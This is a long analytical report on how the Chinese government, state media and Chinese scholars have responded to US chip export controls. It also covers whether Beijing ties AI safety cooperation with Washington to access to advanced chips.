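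The strongest evidence that China retaliated for the chip controls is its December 2024 ban on exports of critical minerals, including gallium and germanium. The ban applied only to the United States and came a day after the Biden administration's largest package of chip controls that year. The ministry's spokesperson complained the same day that Washington was abusing export controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) calls the ban retaliation for the chip curbs, while VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says only that it was "widely seen" that way. Gallium and germanium are used in chips and military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. The rare earth controls of April 2025 were part of the tariff war, although they also affected American chipmakers.

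In 2025 Beijing traded minerals for relief from American export controls. Under a framework reached in London in June, China agreed to approve rare earth exports, and Washington lifted its May restrictions, including those on chip-design software. A second exchange followed in the autumn. Washington extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies, and China responded with rules that copied the American method. Under those rules, a foreign company might need a Chinese licence to sell goods containing Chinese rare earths, with closer review if the buyer made advanced chips. After the Busan summit, each side suspended its measure for a year. Neither exchange included AI safety, and the US chip rules of 2022 to 2024 stayed in force.

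In 2026 the ministry explicitly tied some of its measures to specific US actions. In June it barred exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to 10 American organisations. A spokesperson attributed this to Washington's additions to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). In August the ministry announced a wider set of measures, including some on drone parts and an inquiry into imported office printers, and said it was responding to actions by the Federal Communications Commission and the Department of Homeland Security. It called these measures "generally restrained" and promised more if Washington introduced new restrictions, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

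Three weeks before the June bans, the United States issued guidance on chip sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, but it drew no comparable response from China. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reported that a Commerce Ministry spokeswoman urged Washington to "correct its wrong practices" and stop discriminating against China. The guidance may have seemed too minor to punish, since BIS presented it as a restatement of existing rules.

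### The silence at the summits of 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what China says the visit produced, including tariff cuts, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Chip controls are not on the list. The Korea Times reported that Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, found this "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden.

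This may be partly because the Americans refused to discuss the controls. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the US had taken national security export controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks. He also said no one had brought them up when He Lifeng and Scott Bessent discussed AI safety in New York a few days earlier. But Biden had also refused to bargain over the controls, and Xi still complained to him and had the complaint published.

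Chan thinks that Beijing has grown more confident in its own chips and more comfortable with the existing controls. Triolo agrees that Beijing is probably pleased with its industry's progress, but he also points to domestic politics. Powerful groups in Washington want tighter controls and powerful groups in China want more self-reliance, so neither government would want to publicize a concession. If he is right, the omission does not show whether the two sides discussed the controls. Chinese officials had not dropped the subject either. The day after the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI.

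Triolo also predicted that Beijing would push back hard against new controls. The first test came in November, when the US Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". Xi did not mention chips at the meeting two days later, according to China's account. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official English version, reports that he asked the two sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade, and to coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

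Other versions include a line that may allude to the chip rule. Xi said that disagreements the two sides could not resolve at once "should be constructively managed to prevent conflicts from escalating", as translated in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Xinhua's Korean report, *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), also includes the line, but the English text on the government's website omits it. A Bloomberg article carried by NDTV called it a veiled reference to the new American measures. The date makes that plausible, but the line could equally well refer to a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs.

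State media were more direct. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published the same day, the trade scholar He Weiwen called the remote-access rule a new source of friction and said Washington needed to take concrete steps to address it. So Beijing had not barred public discussion of the subject, though it had kept it out of Xi's own remarks.

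A wish to protect the truce explains the combination of a warm summit and a ministry's angry threat better than confidence in Chinese chips does, because the new rule threatened computing power that Chinese companies were renting abroad and could not quickly replace at home. Xi could leave the threat to a ministry, which can withdraw it more easily than he can, and keep his own relations with Trump friendly. This approach also suits a government that hopes to discourage further controls but no longer expects to remove the existing ones.

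### Whether countermeasures followed

Beijing could have carried out its threat simply by letting its suspension of the December 2024 minerals ban lapse on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. A ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes, and so do the general licence requirements. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stressed to VOA that China had extended a pause but had not dismantled its controls.

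Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry institute, told Global Times that the decision showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". He told Bloomberg, in the article carried by Hindustan Times, that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and added, "We do have many options." Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, while retaining "a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further.

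On 30 November the ministry announced new export controls on legged robots fast or tough enough for military use. The controls take effect on 29 December and cover exports to all countries. The ministry cited uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal and said it had informed governments with which China holds regular talks on export controls, according to Daily Sabah's *China tightens robot export controls, Unitree shares slide*. Despite their suspicious timing, the controls are weak evidence that Beijing had carried out its threat, because officials did not connect them to chips and they hurt Chinese exporters such as Unitree, which earns 40% of its revenue abroad.

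The next day a ministry spokesperson returned to the remote-access rule, calling it an attempt "to suppress China's artificial intelligence development" (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*, 2026). This charge is again about Washington's aim, but it concerns the AI industry rather than China's development as a whole. The spokesperson listed the rule among a series of American measures and urged Washington to stop adding to them, but announced no countermeasure.

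Beijing may already have the means to retaliate. Martin reports in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* that during 2026 China's State Council issued decrees that let the authorities seize the Chinese assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign rules and export controls. The Commerce Ministry calls the new laws defensive and says that they target no particular country. In principle, officials could use them against a company that obeyed the remote-access rule, and could choose which case to pursue and when. The truce also gives Beijing two more dates on which it could retaliate by letting a suspension end: 10 January 2027 for the wider rare earth controls, and 27 January for the minerals ban.

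## The claim in Chinese media that the controls backfired

Chinese officials mostly describe the chip controls as harmful to China. State media often add that the controls also helped China by forcing Chinese companies to make what they used to buy.

The weak form of this claim is that Chinese companies kept advancing despite the controls, and the strong form is that they are further ahead than they would have been with free access to American chips. A new phone or AI model can support the weak form but not the strong one, which depends on what those companies would otherwise have built. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* makes the related point that Chinese progress can show that the controls miss some of their aims without showing that they are useless.

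### Huawei's Mate 60

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, during a visit to China by Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the controls. SupplyChainBrain reported that many Chinese people assumed Huawei had chosen the date deliberately. The phone reached 5G speeds, which US rules were supposed to prevent, and its processor was made in a Chinese factory.

The Global Times wrote in an editorial, quoted by TechCentral, that Huawei's return was "enough to prove that the US's extreme suppression has failed". China Daily headlined another editorial *Huawei smartphone thumbs nose at US sanctions* (2023). A week later, China Daily's *US cannot deprive China of right to development* (2023) told American politicians to expect more such shocks if they thought export controls could stop China.

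Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the processor, and SMIC, China's most advanced processor maker, manufactured it with a 7-nanometre process. (The number refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines made only by the Dutch company ASML, which is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC used older machines, as TSMC had done for its own 7-nanometre chips by 2018. CSIS calls the result a legitimate breakthrough and rates the design at least as good as the best Western chips of that generation. But Huawei was already selling phones with 7-nanometre processors made by TSMC in 2018. It later lost that supply, and in 2023 it regained the ability to sell such phones by using a Chinese manufacturer.

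The chip also relied more on foreign technology than the editorials implied. CSIS says that every 7-nanometre factory in the world relies on controlled American technology, and industry experts told it that China's toolmakers together could not supply even 10% of the types of advanced equipment such a factory needs. Industry officials thought Huawei had probably designed the chip with pirated American software. The phone's memory came from SK Hynix, a South Korean company that said it had stopped dealing with Huawei.

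Older machines also make production slower and more expensive. Kirk Yang, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2023) that a company in this position was "probably losing money on every chip" and might take two or three times as long to make one. This was an outsider's estimate, since neither company had published its costs.

SMIC had been working on the process since at least early 2020, so the controls of October 2022 cannot have prompted it. Earlier American restrictions may have done more to prompt it, because in 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, which left SMIC as Huawei's main alternative. The Mate 60 is therefore reasonable evidence that restrictions on Huawei pushed it towards a domestic supplier, but poor evidence that they made it stronger, since Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, compared with 240 million in 2019.

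### DeepSeek's cheap models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. State media have cited DeepSeek ever since. In September 2026 China Daily was still using its success to argue that American efforts to hold back Chinese AI had failed, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In the China Daily opinion article *Divergence without divorce*, Chen and Chen (2025) presented R1 as an example of "affordable scalability" and gave its reported training cost as $5 million to $6 million.

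That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on. The company multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million. The figure covers V3's final training run and leaves out earlier research, experiments and the additional training that turned V3 into R1.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek trained both models on Nvidia H800s. The H800 was one of the chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 thresholds. China's best-known success under the controls therefore relied on American chips that the first version of the controls had allowed. In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never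 been money.

A better argument for the strong claim is that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. The H800 passes data to other chips more slowly than the H100 does, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to reduce the resulting slowdown. Jin and colleagues found signs of a wider change. Around major US policy events, developers made more copies of open-source language-model projects to work on, with the weekly rate rising by 0.143 copies per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power.

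The study presents these findings as associations. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to turn to open models. DeepSeek also published many of its methods for improving efficiency, so American companies can use them too, and on far more chips. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that DeepSeek's engineering was "genuinely impressive" but that companies at the frontier need both efficiency and computing power.

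### The H20 and the H200

In July 2025 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 chip in China again. Some Chinese commentators called this relaxation of the controls a trap to prolong China's dependence, according to ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips*. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" (hidden means of outside access) in the chip. The regulator said, in a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking and that American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies mature.

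The next day, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs", as quoted in Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to CCTV, then called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to 3DTested's *China state media says Nvidia H20 GPUs are unsafe and outdated*.

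The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that one existed. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May to require location checks in controlled chips, but it was a proposal for future chips, not evidence about those already on sale. The worry was not absurd, because James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that Nvidia had reportedly built a way to verify where its chips are. Verifying a chip's location is still much less than being able to control it remotely. The account's complaint that the H20 was not "advanced" was the easiest of its three to defend, because Nvidia had deliberately weakened the chip to meet American limits.

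A young editor posted the commentary on a People's Daily account on the social media service WeChat, in a chatty style and with a video, and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". It never appeared in the printed newspaper, according to David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. People's Daily is the Party's main newspaper, and its commentary pages convey the leadership's views. Bandurski thinks the post was meant to make Nvidia squirm without committing the leadership to a formal accusation. Many foreign outlets attributed it to People's Daily, and those that missed the difference made the threat look more official than it was.

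After the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the more powerful H200, Beijing's actions mattered more than any commentary. It reportedly discouraged state-linked companies from using the chip before allowing capped purchases. A 2026 Global Times headline paired the prospect of tighter American curbs with the words "as China advances domestic alternatives". But Beijing would not have needed a cap if Chinese companies had not wanted the chip, so the slow sales do not show that they had outgrown Nvidia.

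### Why state media would tell the story anyway

The claim that the controls backfired makes the drawbacks of self-reliance easier to accept in China. A company that has to use a slower Chinese chip can see this as contributing to a national victory, and the Party can take credit for the strategy. Abroad, the claim suggests to American companies that they are losing sales for nothing, and to other countries that Chinese technology is a safe choice.

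The claim that the controls backfired is hard to reconcile with Xi's complaint to Biden that they had seriously harmed China's interests. If the controls made China stronger, Beijing would have little reason to ask for their removal. The two claims could both be true if short-term damage led to long-term gains. But the Party does not need to choose between them, because state media can emphasize the harm when Beijing wants sympathy and the gains when it wants to show confidence.

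The Party controls these outlets, so an editor could hardly run a campaign on how well the American controls were working. The outlets present a successful phone as proof that the controls failed and permission to buy a chip as a trap. The frequency of the story in state media is therefore almost no evidence of whether it is true.

*Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* (Carothers, 2024) tracks criticism in 1,776 People's Daily editorials about the United States published between 2004 and 2023. It finds three recurring themes: America is dangerous, has bad values and is in decline. Criticism rose sharply from 2018 and 2019, years before the October 2022 rule. In 2019 and 2020, an editorial on at least one of these themes appeared every 3.4 days on average. *America the Failure?* (Carothers and Freedman, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of a similar set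 of editorials, also finds a sustained rise from 2018.

The backfire story combines the themes of danger and decline, since in it a hostile America attacks China and fails. It also fits Carothers' finding that editorials often criticise America to make China look better by comparison. One message he found was that Huawei had fought off the Trump administration's attack with the Party's help and was stronger than ever. But Huawei's revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021, and it sold its budget phone brand.

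Criticism was also less frequent when Beijing wanted better relations. Carothers found dips in 2015 and 2017, and a smaller one in 2023, when People's Daily ran a series on cooperation during and after Xi's November meeting with Biden. The US had tightened the chip controls a month before that meeting, so the tone of the editorials followed diplomacy more closely than chip policy. But the study covers American topics in general and only one newspaper, and more combative outlets such as Global Times may follow a different pattern.

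### Chinese doubts about the story

Some Chinese commentators have been more careful. Global Voices (2023) reported that members of China's tech community examined the Mate 60's chips soon after its launch and concluded that the manufacturer had used old technology. Even Xinhua's *Tech suppression futile in containing China's innovation progress*, a triumphant article from September 2023, acknowledged that a gap remained in chipmaking. It relied on tests by the American company Bloomberg for evidence of the phone's speed.

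Chen and Chen argue that export controls speed up China's search for substitutes and that clever system design can make up for weaker chips. But they concede that American policy "slows China's access to high-end hardware" and that the United States leads in advanced chipmaking. Their position is close to the weak form of the claim, and it appeared in a state newspaper, although one whose English-language readers are mostly foreign.

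Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave the most authoritative qualification of this claim. In February 2025 he told Xi that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about domestic chips, and said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Four months later, in a front-page interview in People's Daily, he said that Huawei's chips were still a generation behind America's and that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements, but that the company could compensate by linking many chips together. Ren had reason to be modest, since boasting could invite tighter controls. Even so, the interview shows that the Party's own newspaper could print an admission of weakness if it came with a message of confidence.

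### American safety warnings as a pretext

In 2026 Chinese state media also described AI safety as a way to suppress China. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on leading AI developers to slow down. In it he also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote access to foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

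Global Times responded with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper wrote that the essay's true agenda was to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the editorial objected to the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China, action against distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights (a model's parameters).

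Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) also proposed a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the newspaper's experts said that costly safety tests would burden smaller rivals more than the leading companies. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed to a tension in the essay, in which Amodei says a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation but wants to widen the American lead first (Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*).

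Amodei himself connected safety to chip controls, so the commentators did not invent the link. Two months later, the November rule restricted remote access to chips, as he had asked, although Bessent had also pressed for it. The evidence for the further claim that the safety warnings are a pretext is weak. Someone who believes that advanced AI is dangerous could sincerely want both a slower pace and a larger lead over a government he distrusts. A commercial interest in tests that burden smaller rivals would not make the danger unreal.

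The commentary did acknowledge the danger. Global Times wrote that legitimate safety concerns "require global discussion", and its editorial warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. China Daily, which also accused Amodei and his allies of trying to blunt China's advance, called the planned AI safety dialogue with the United States an opportunity for practical engagement. As the mistrust account predicts, the commentary accepted AI safety as a subject but was suspicious of American proposals about it.

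These articles appeared less than two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington, when Carothers' findings would suggest restraint. They may have run anyway because they attacked a company whose call for a slowdown Trump had also rejected. Global Times quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, in support, since he had accused the slowdown's supporters of "regulatory capture". China's Foreign Ministry was milder. Asked about Amodei's view of China on 14 September, its spokesman warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for all parties to develop AI together.

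## What Chinese scholars and think tanks have written

Chinese scholars mostly share the official view that the chip controls are a form of containment, but some are franker than state media about the damage. The scholars who write about AI safety generally want to cooperate with the United States on it. None of those discussed below explicitly makes cooperation conditional on relief from the controls, though one group comes close.

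### Who writes, and what they can say

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is the closest of these institutions to the state. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), a survey of Chinese-language writing for the French think tank Institut Montaigne, identifies it as the think tank of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 May 2026, the day Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit, CICIR's specialists on the United States published *The Great Changes in the World*, a paper on how China and the United States could coexist. It proposed "constructive strategic stability". Xi used the phrase with Trump the next day, as Shi reported in *How China and the US can coexist peacefully*, so CICIR probably knew what he was going to say.

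The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is a state body. Universities are state-run too, but their professors write under their own names and do not speak for a ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, founded Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Fudan University in Shanghai has a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, and scholars at Peking University write on both export controls and military AI.

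All of them can criticise how the government carries out its policies. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, complained in September 2026 that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for its AI talks with Washington (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Questioning the policies themselves is riskier. In January 2022 an institute at Peking University published a report concluding that technological decoupling would hurt both countries, and China probably more. The report soon disappeared from the institute's website. Duchâtel and colleagues add that Chinese experts are expected to hide their doubts from foreigners. An admission of weakness is better evidence of what its author believes than a boast, because the author had some reason to leave the admission out.

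### What Washington wants

The writers surveyed by Duchâtel and colleagues tend to see each US decision to tighten or loosen chip controls as a tactical move within a long-term strategy of containment. Li Yan of CICIR called the American approach an "ecosystem war" and wrote in September 2025 that China could not "harbor any illusions" about how long the contest would last.

*Evolutionary Analysis of Foreign Technology Export Controls and Response Strategies* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this view. Two of its four authors work at institutes under China's Ministry of Science and Technology, and another is at Peking University. They accept that controlling technology for national security is normal international practice, but say that Washington has made such controls the main instrument for containing China. They count 88 of 97 changed technical limits on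 the main US control list as aimed at China.

They also say that once China masters a controlled technology, foreign governments lift the control or raise the limit by a generation so that imports can undercut the new Chinese product. By this reasoning, both tightening and loosening hurt China, which makes the charge of containment hard to disprove. A regulator has a simpler reason to loosen such a control, since blocking sales of something the buyer can already make costs exporters money and protects little. The length of the list is also weak evidence of containment, because by the study's own count it restricted about 77% of its categories for China in 2023, but also about 60% for Japan, an American ally.

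Other scholars see more than one motive. Xiao Junpeng of China Foreign Affairs University and Zhang Ting of CICIR compared the controls with American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s. They concluded that American chip companies lobbied for the earlier measures, while the government now imposes controls that hurt its own companies' sales. If they are right, the current controls are not ordinary protectionism.

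Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan and deputy director of its AI governance centre, told a Chinese news site that the aim of US technology policy toward China has changed with each administration (Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, 2026). Trump's first administration tried to stop particular Chinese companies from obtaining American technology. Biden's tried to limit how capable China's best AI could become, by controlling each step needed to build it. Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards. Cai sees disagreement inside Washington too. She says the Defense Department plans for the worst case, while the Commerce Department worries that excessive controls would make American companies lose their markets and speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. She thinks all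 sides agree that China is the main rival and argue only about how to compete.

Her account helps explain reversals such as the one on Nvidia's H20 chip. Zhang Xin of the University of International Business and Economics gave four reasons for that decision, including the weak military case against the chip and Nvidia's losses. None of them suggests that Washington had stopped trying to stay ahead.

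### How much harm the controls did

He and colleagues give the bleakest assessment, writing that foreign controls place "severe external constraints" on China and could trap it in "low-end lock-in", where it makes simpler products while other countries keep the advanced ones. They consider quick breakthroughs unlikely in high-end chips, aircraft engines and scientific instruments. They expected the gaps in China's chip supply to worsen once the United States, Europe and Japan coordinated their controls.

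The study also reports damage to science. The number of researchers with both Chinese and American affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021, and the United States issued 38% fewer student visas to Chinese citizens in the first ten months of 2022 than a year earlier. The pandemic probably explains some of both declines, and chip controls explain very little, since most of the declines came before October 2022. The authors advise on science policy and may also have had a professional reason to be gloomy, since a severe assessment supports their case for more research funding.

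An analyst at a Shenzhen electronics industry think tank, writing under the pen name Fei Junzi, was more hopeful. In 2025, Fei used the slogan "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration" (短期承压, 长期加速) to predict that the controls would eventually help Chinese innovation, citing Huawei's AI chips and Chinese software for designing less advanced chips. Fei also expected the United States to keep its lead in the most advanced chips and China to lead in older types. Duchâtel and colleagues present the slogan as what experts hope will happen.

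In August 2026 Cai questioned the claim that controls make China stronger. She said they had failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. But a benefit from outside pressure, she said, "is possible, but it is not automatic". She expects costs to rise first, then domestic substitutes to follow, and a leap in capability to come only after a long process, if at all. If companies merely duplicate each other's work or make poor substitutes, she said, the pressure could "entrench the technology gap". She called advanced chips, along with the factories, memory, packaging and software they depend on, China's most conspicuous bottleneck.

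Cai said this in an interview with Guancha, a nationalist site read mainly in China, so she was not softening her views for foreigners. The site's editors were willing to publish remarks that directly qualify state media's preferred account.

### What China should do

Almost all these writers recommend self-reliance, and the state was paying scholars to study it well before October 2022. In April 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a government research funder, called for research proposals on how to overcome the country's "chokepoint" problem. The US had cut ZTE off from American suppliers a year earlier, and Canada had arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at American request in December 2018. The US put Huawei on the Entity List less than a month after the call for proposals.

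*Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha, 2023) reports that the foundation announced the grants in April 2020. Six scholars led the programme, with dozens of researchers working under them for a year. The grants were small. Chen Jin, an innovation scholar at Tsinghua, received 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for the main project. He and a co-author concluded that China's way of organising research could not solve the problem, because departments did not coordinate adequately, and they called for decisions to be made at a higher level. In 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which resembles what they had proposed.

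Zhang Zhihe of Shaanxi Normal University led the project on chips and worked closely with the memory maker YMTC. His team found that YMTC, unlike its foreign rivals, could not yet pay for research out of its profits, and recommended more training, more basic science and closer cooperation between universities and companies. Zhang also co-wrote a paper on Japan, which gave in to American pressure over chips in the 1980s and then stagnated for a long time. The paper contrasted Japan with China, which it said was standing up to Washington, helped by self-reliance.

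This programme shows that officials and scholars were already treating chokepoints as a national problem more than two years before the October 2022 rule. Earlier American measures against Chinese companies had given them good reason to, and the later controls may have made the work more urgent.

He and colleagues turned the idea into a method. They propose using foreign control lists as task lists for Chinese research, and treating changes in the lists as a measure of Chinese progress. If Beijing did this, new US controls would help set Chinese research priorities. They also want the government to buy domestic products and compensate companies for the risk of using them.

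The same study recommends keeping China open through joint research with other countries, foreign-funded laboratories in China and easier conditions for foreign scientists. Xiao warned in *Beyond the AI Race* that dividing the world's technology in two would slow innovation and make global risks harder to manage. These scholars want China to be able to do without American technology, but not to cut itself off. Shen Yi of Fudan was blunter, writing after Beijing summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip in July 2025 that a company that depends on foreign components is building a house on someone else's foundation.

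Looser controls would probably not change this advice. Duchâtel and colleagues report that Chinese analysts expect China to stay on the same course even if Washington eases its restrictions. Zhang Xin thought that H20 sales might slow the switch to Chinese chips for a time, but that buyers would remember earlier shortages.

### Safety cooperation and whether it depends on chips

The day after CICIR published its paper, Cai set out her terms for cooperation in China Daily (*Shared safety responsibility*, 2026). She wrote that China "will not accept being folded passively" into risk assessment or technology review systems that the United States defines alone. She would accept exchanges on testing methods, shared terms for risks and reports of safety incidents. She rejects treating one country's test results as an international standard, and using safety as a pretext for "intrusive audits" of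 a model's weights or training data. American proposals to put outside evaluators inside AI laboratories would be hard to reconcile with her objection to such audits.

Cai assumes that the United States is unlikely to relax its control over key technologies and proposes cooperation anyway. She does not ask for chips in return, but she insists on equal standing in setting the rules. In August she said that advanced chips were unlikely to become a focus of cooperation in the near term, and recommended subjects on which neither side would have to reveal its most sensitive technology, including human control of nuclear weapons and tests of whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build.

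*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at her centre, came closer to linking chips to AI talks. It called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in those talks. The three objected to the American terms for selling Nvidia's H200, under which the US government takes a share of the revenue and the chips must pass through the United States for testing. They wrote that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. But they welcomed the planned safety dialogue and expected contacts between officials to continue in the meantime. They did not make chip access a condition for talks, although a negotiator could easily turn their test of sincerity into one.

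Xiao argues against linkage most directly, writing in *Beyond the AI Race* that the two countries should "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes narrow technical exchanges, such as comparing safety tests or rehearsing what to do when an AI system fails. She worries, among other things, that a government might mistake such a failure for an attack.

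By September Xiao had more specific proposals, including emergency contacts in each government and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She also wrote that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". Her request would leave existing controls in place. The remote-access rule of November 2026 went against this advice.

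Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao has taken a similar position since at least 2024. In *Keeping the genie bottled*, published two weeks after the first official AI talks in Geneva, Sun and Zhang Xueyu put American competition with China, including the export controls, first among the obstacles to cooperation. They did not expect Washington to loosen the controls soon, but still recommended regular talks and small pilot projects. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a CISS collection published in June 2026, Sun suggested that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". He again set no condition about chips, and proposed to begin by asking Britain, France and Russia to join the US-Chinese agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons.

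CICIR's May 2026 paper treats loss of control over AI as a shared problem. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the paper warns that losing control could cause nuclear, biological or financial crises, and maintains that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules. It cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos to show how urgent this is. The newsletter's summary mentions no condition about chips.

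Three weeks later, Li Yan drew a different lesson from the same model in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026). Anthropic had said Mythos was too dangerous for general release and had given access only to selected users, including the American and British governments. Li called this an "exclusive AI club" and an escalation of technological containment that made self-reliance more urgent for China. She still favours cooperation on AI risks through multilateral bodies, and does not make that cooperation conditional on chips.

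Her article fits the mistrust account, but she was reacting to being shut out of a model. Wang and Zhang (2026) objected in similar terms in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, after the US government told Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its newest models. Chip controls may have prepared Chinese readers to interpret model restrictions this way, but model restrictions could produce the same suspicion on their own.

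Beijing could easily have had scholars suggest trading safety cooperation for chips, because it could disown them if Washington objected. These scholars proposed no such trade, which is modest evidence that Beijing did not strictly tie safety cooperation to chip access, at least in 2026.

### How much the writing reveals

Much of the writing on cooperation appeared when it was useful to Beijing. Sun, Xiao, Cai and CICIR all published between 11 and 14 May 2026, as the two governments prepared to announce a dialogue. The introduction to the CISS collection then repeated, almost word for word, a Foreign Ministry statement of 19 May about what the two "major AI powers" should do together. But the ideas are older than the summit. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. In March, Xiao wrote that the two countries had a duty not to become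 "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk" (*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*). The summit probably affected the timing and prominence of these scholars' publications more than their opinions.

CISS has held unofficial AI talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019, so its scholars' careers also benefit when dialogue is in favour. A scholar who thought such talks were a trap would have had good reason not to say so that May.

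Foreign readers also depend on what others choose to translate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, collected Chinese warnings about extinction and deceptive models in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). On its own, that collection gives the impression of a country worried about AI, but Duchâtel and colleagues, who draw largely on different specialists, describe one preparing for a long technological struggle. Cai writes about both subjects and sees no contradiction between competing over chips and cooperating on safety.

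Publishing proposals also does not guarantee influence. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argued in June 2026 that experts in China do not form "independent centers of pressure" on AI policy. The chokepoint programme is a good test of that claim because its researchers had unusual access. Eight senior officials assessed Zhang Zhihe's reports, according to his university, and a confidential one went to Liu He, then the vice premier responsible for the economy. But Laha found that some reforms matching the programme's advice were already under way, and thinks the research probably just added support for them. There is no comparable public record of who in government read the proposals by Cai, Xiao and Sun.

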